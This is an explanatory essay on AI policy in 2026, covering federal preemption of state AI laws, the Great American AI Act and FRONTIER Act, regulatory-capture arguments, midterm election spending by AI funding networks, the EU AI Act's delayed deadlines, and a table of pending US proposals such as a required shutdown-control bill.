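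The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national AI standard to replace differing state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

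### Preemption and the Great American AI Act

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with four other members. The draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo outside audits twice a year. In exchange, it would put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build and train models. States could still regulate how people use AI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would override AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to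 publish summaries of their training data.

Under this division, a state could still have required hospitals to give each purchasing agent its own credential, because that is a rule about use, but it couldn't have forbidden developers to penalise a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning. A spending limit inside an ordering tool would have been harder to classify, because the tool is outside the model. The draft would therefore have stopped states from writing design rules for models, while the federal government would have required audits instead of writing such rules itself.

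Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. At a debate in December, Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

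At the same debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the best argument for a national standard: state laws can conflict. Some require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. This is a real problem for online services, but it doesn't concern the building of frontier models. When two states set different deadlines for reporting an AI incident, a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

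In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would stop states from adding obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those areas don't obviously include how a developer trains a model, so states might have more freedom to write design rules than under the June draft, unless courts read the clause broadly.

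On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. If it gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override California's usual 15 days. Other state laws would be harder to compare. One state might require developers to keep all of an agent's reasoning for investigators, while another might require them to delete it quickly to protect people's privacy. Each state could call its own law more protective, and someone would have to decide between them.

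The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Even so, a lawsuit may discourage a state before any court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still undecided.

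### Do large developers want rules that only they can afford?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was hurting start-ups.

The charge makes economic sense if compliance has a large fixed cost. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that brings in $100 million. The large company might welcome the law solely because it would drive the small one out of business.

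An exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue would reverse this advantage. The small company would pay nothing, while a company that had just reached the threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue. Amodei answered Sacks that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties in this way. The FRONTIER Act is also aimed at the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to its co-sponsor Scott Franklin in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could burden small firms much more, because its pause could cover a business that adapted an open model. Amodei opposes a pause, which is hard to explain if he wants to burden smaller competitors.

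Exempting smaller firms doesn't entirely answer the charge that legislation favors large developers. Large developers can influence the standards that auditors use, and customers may then expect exempt firms to meet those standards too. They can also benefit from a weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws.

In June Anthropic said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In October it circulated a draft bill that would preempt certain state laws. The June statement left room for a strong federal law to replace state ones, so the draft is consistent with it if the draft is strong enough, though Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls the two positions a contradiction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER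 Act. Congress can test the charge of regulatory capture by asking Anthropic to accept a federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, because a company that mainly wanted strict rules would lose little by agreeing.

### Election spending and lobbying

Two funding networks made AI regulation an issue in the 2026 elections. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

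| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Amodei | Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Primary race of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

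Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. It did help defeat Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. But the race mobilised Leading the Future's opponents and led to the protests at OpenAI.

The candidates the network supports don't always agree with it either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation. Money may be more useful for getting access to lawmakers, who can weaken a bill without publicly opposing it.

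Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis of election filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Companies also lobby Congress directly. In federal filings for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total covers everything it lobbied on, including social media, so these figures don't measure how much each company spent lobbying on AI bills.

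### What the midterms changed

Democrats will choose the committee chairs starting January 3, 2027, and will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Voters have given legislators a reason to act. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. But the second question combines two issues, and a voter who objects to a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about how developers build agents.

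Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their own authority. Ted Cruz, the current Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes Hickenlooper's idea but hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

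Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that journalist Shakeel Hashim predicts a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) predicts that little legislation of any kind will succeed, because Trump has promised to use his veto. A narrow bill on catastrophic risk has a better chance of attracting four Republican senators than a broader one, but Trump's opposition could still stop it.

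### Europe's delay

The deadlines for complying with a law can change after it passes, as they did with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses it lists and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products.

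The Commission's main reason for delaying the duties was that the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to build logs under Article 12 without knowing exactly which events to record. But the standards are voluntary aids to compliance, so the duties could have applied without them. Many civil-society groups saw the Commission's wider package as a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed.

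The EU kept to the Act's schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, which are mostly process rules. It postponed the Act's clearest design rules, on logs and human oversight, along with others. When a legislature leaves the details of a design rule to a standards body, companies have a good argument for delay whenever that body is late. The legislature could reduce this risk by putting a simple minimum in the law, such as a list of events that every agent must record.

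### What the American proposals would regulate

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would mainly regulate |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Introduced in the Senate | Testing and monitoring |
| Bipartisan "kill switch" bill | Introduced in the House | Architecture, through a required shutdown control |
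| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers | Training and release |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Loyalty, records and limits on passing authority to other agents |
| AI LEAD Act | In Senate committee | Liability, including for defective designs |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October; not law | Liability for hacking |
| Anthropic's October draft | Circulated among lawmakers | Testing and release |

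The "kill switch" bill contains the clearest design rule of the proposals in the table. Warner's AI AGENT Act would also affect how developers build agents. Cohen and colleagues recommend singling out long-term planning agents, but no proposal in the table does so.

Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. Developers could continue the work if they met these requirements. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could probably pass the bill in the House with Democratic votes alone, but losing Obernolte, its Republican co-author, would make it harder to find four Republican supporters in the Senate.

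The "kill switch" bill still has sponsors from both parties. One of them, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, co-chairs a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members who plan to help write and advance AI bills. A required shutdown control is also easier to explain to voters than a rule about training, so it may be the design rule with the best chance of passing in the next Congress.
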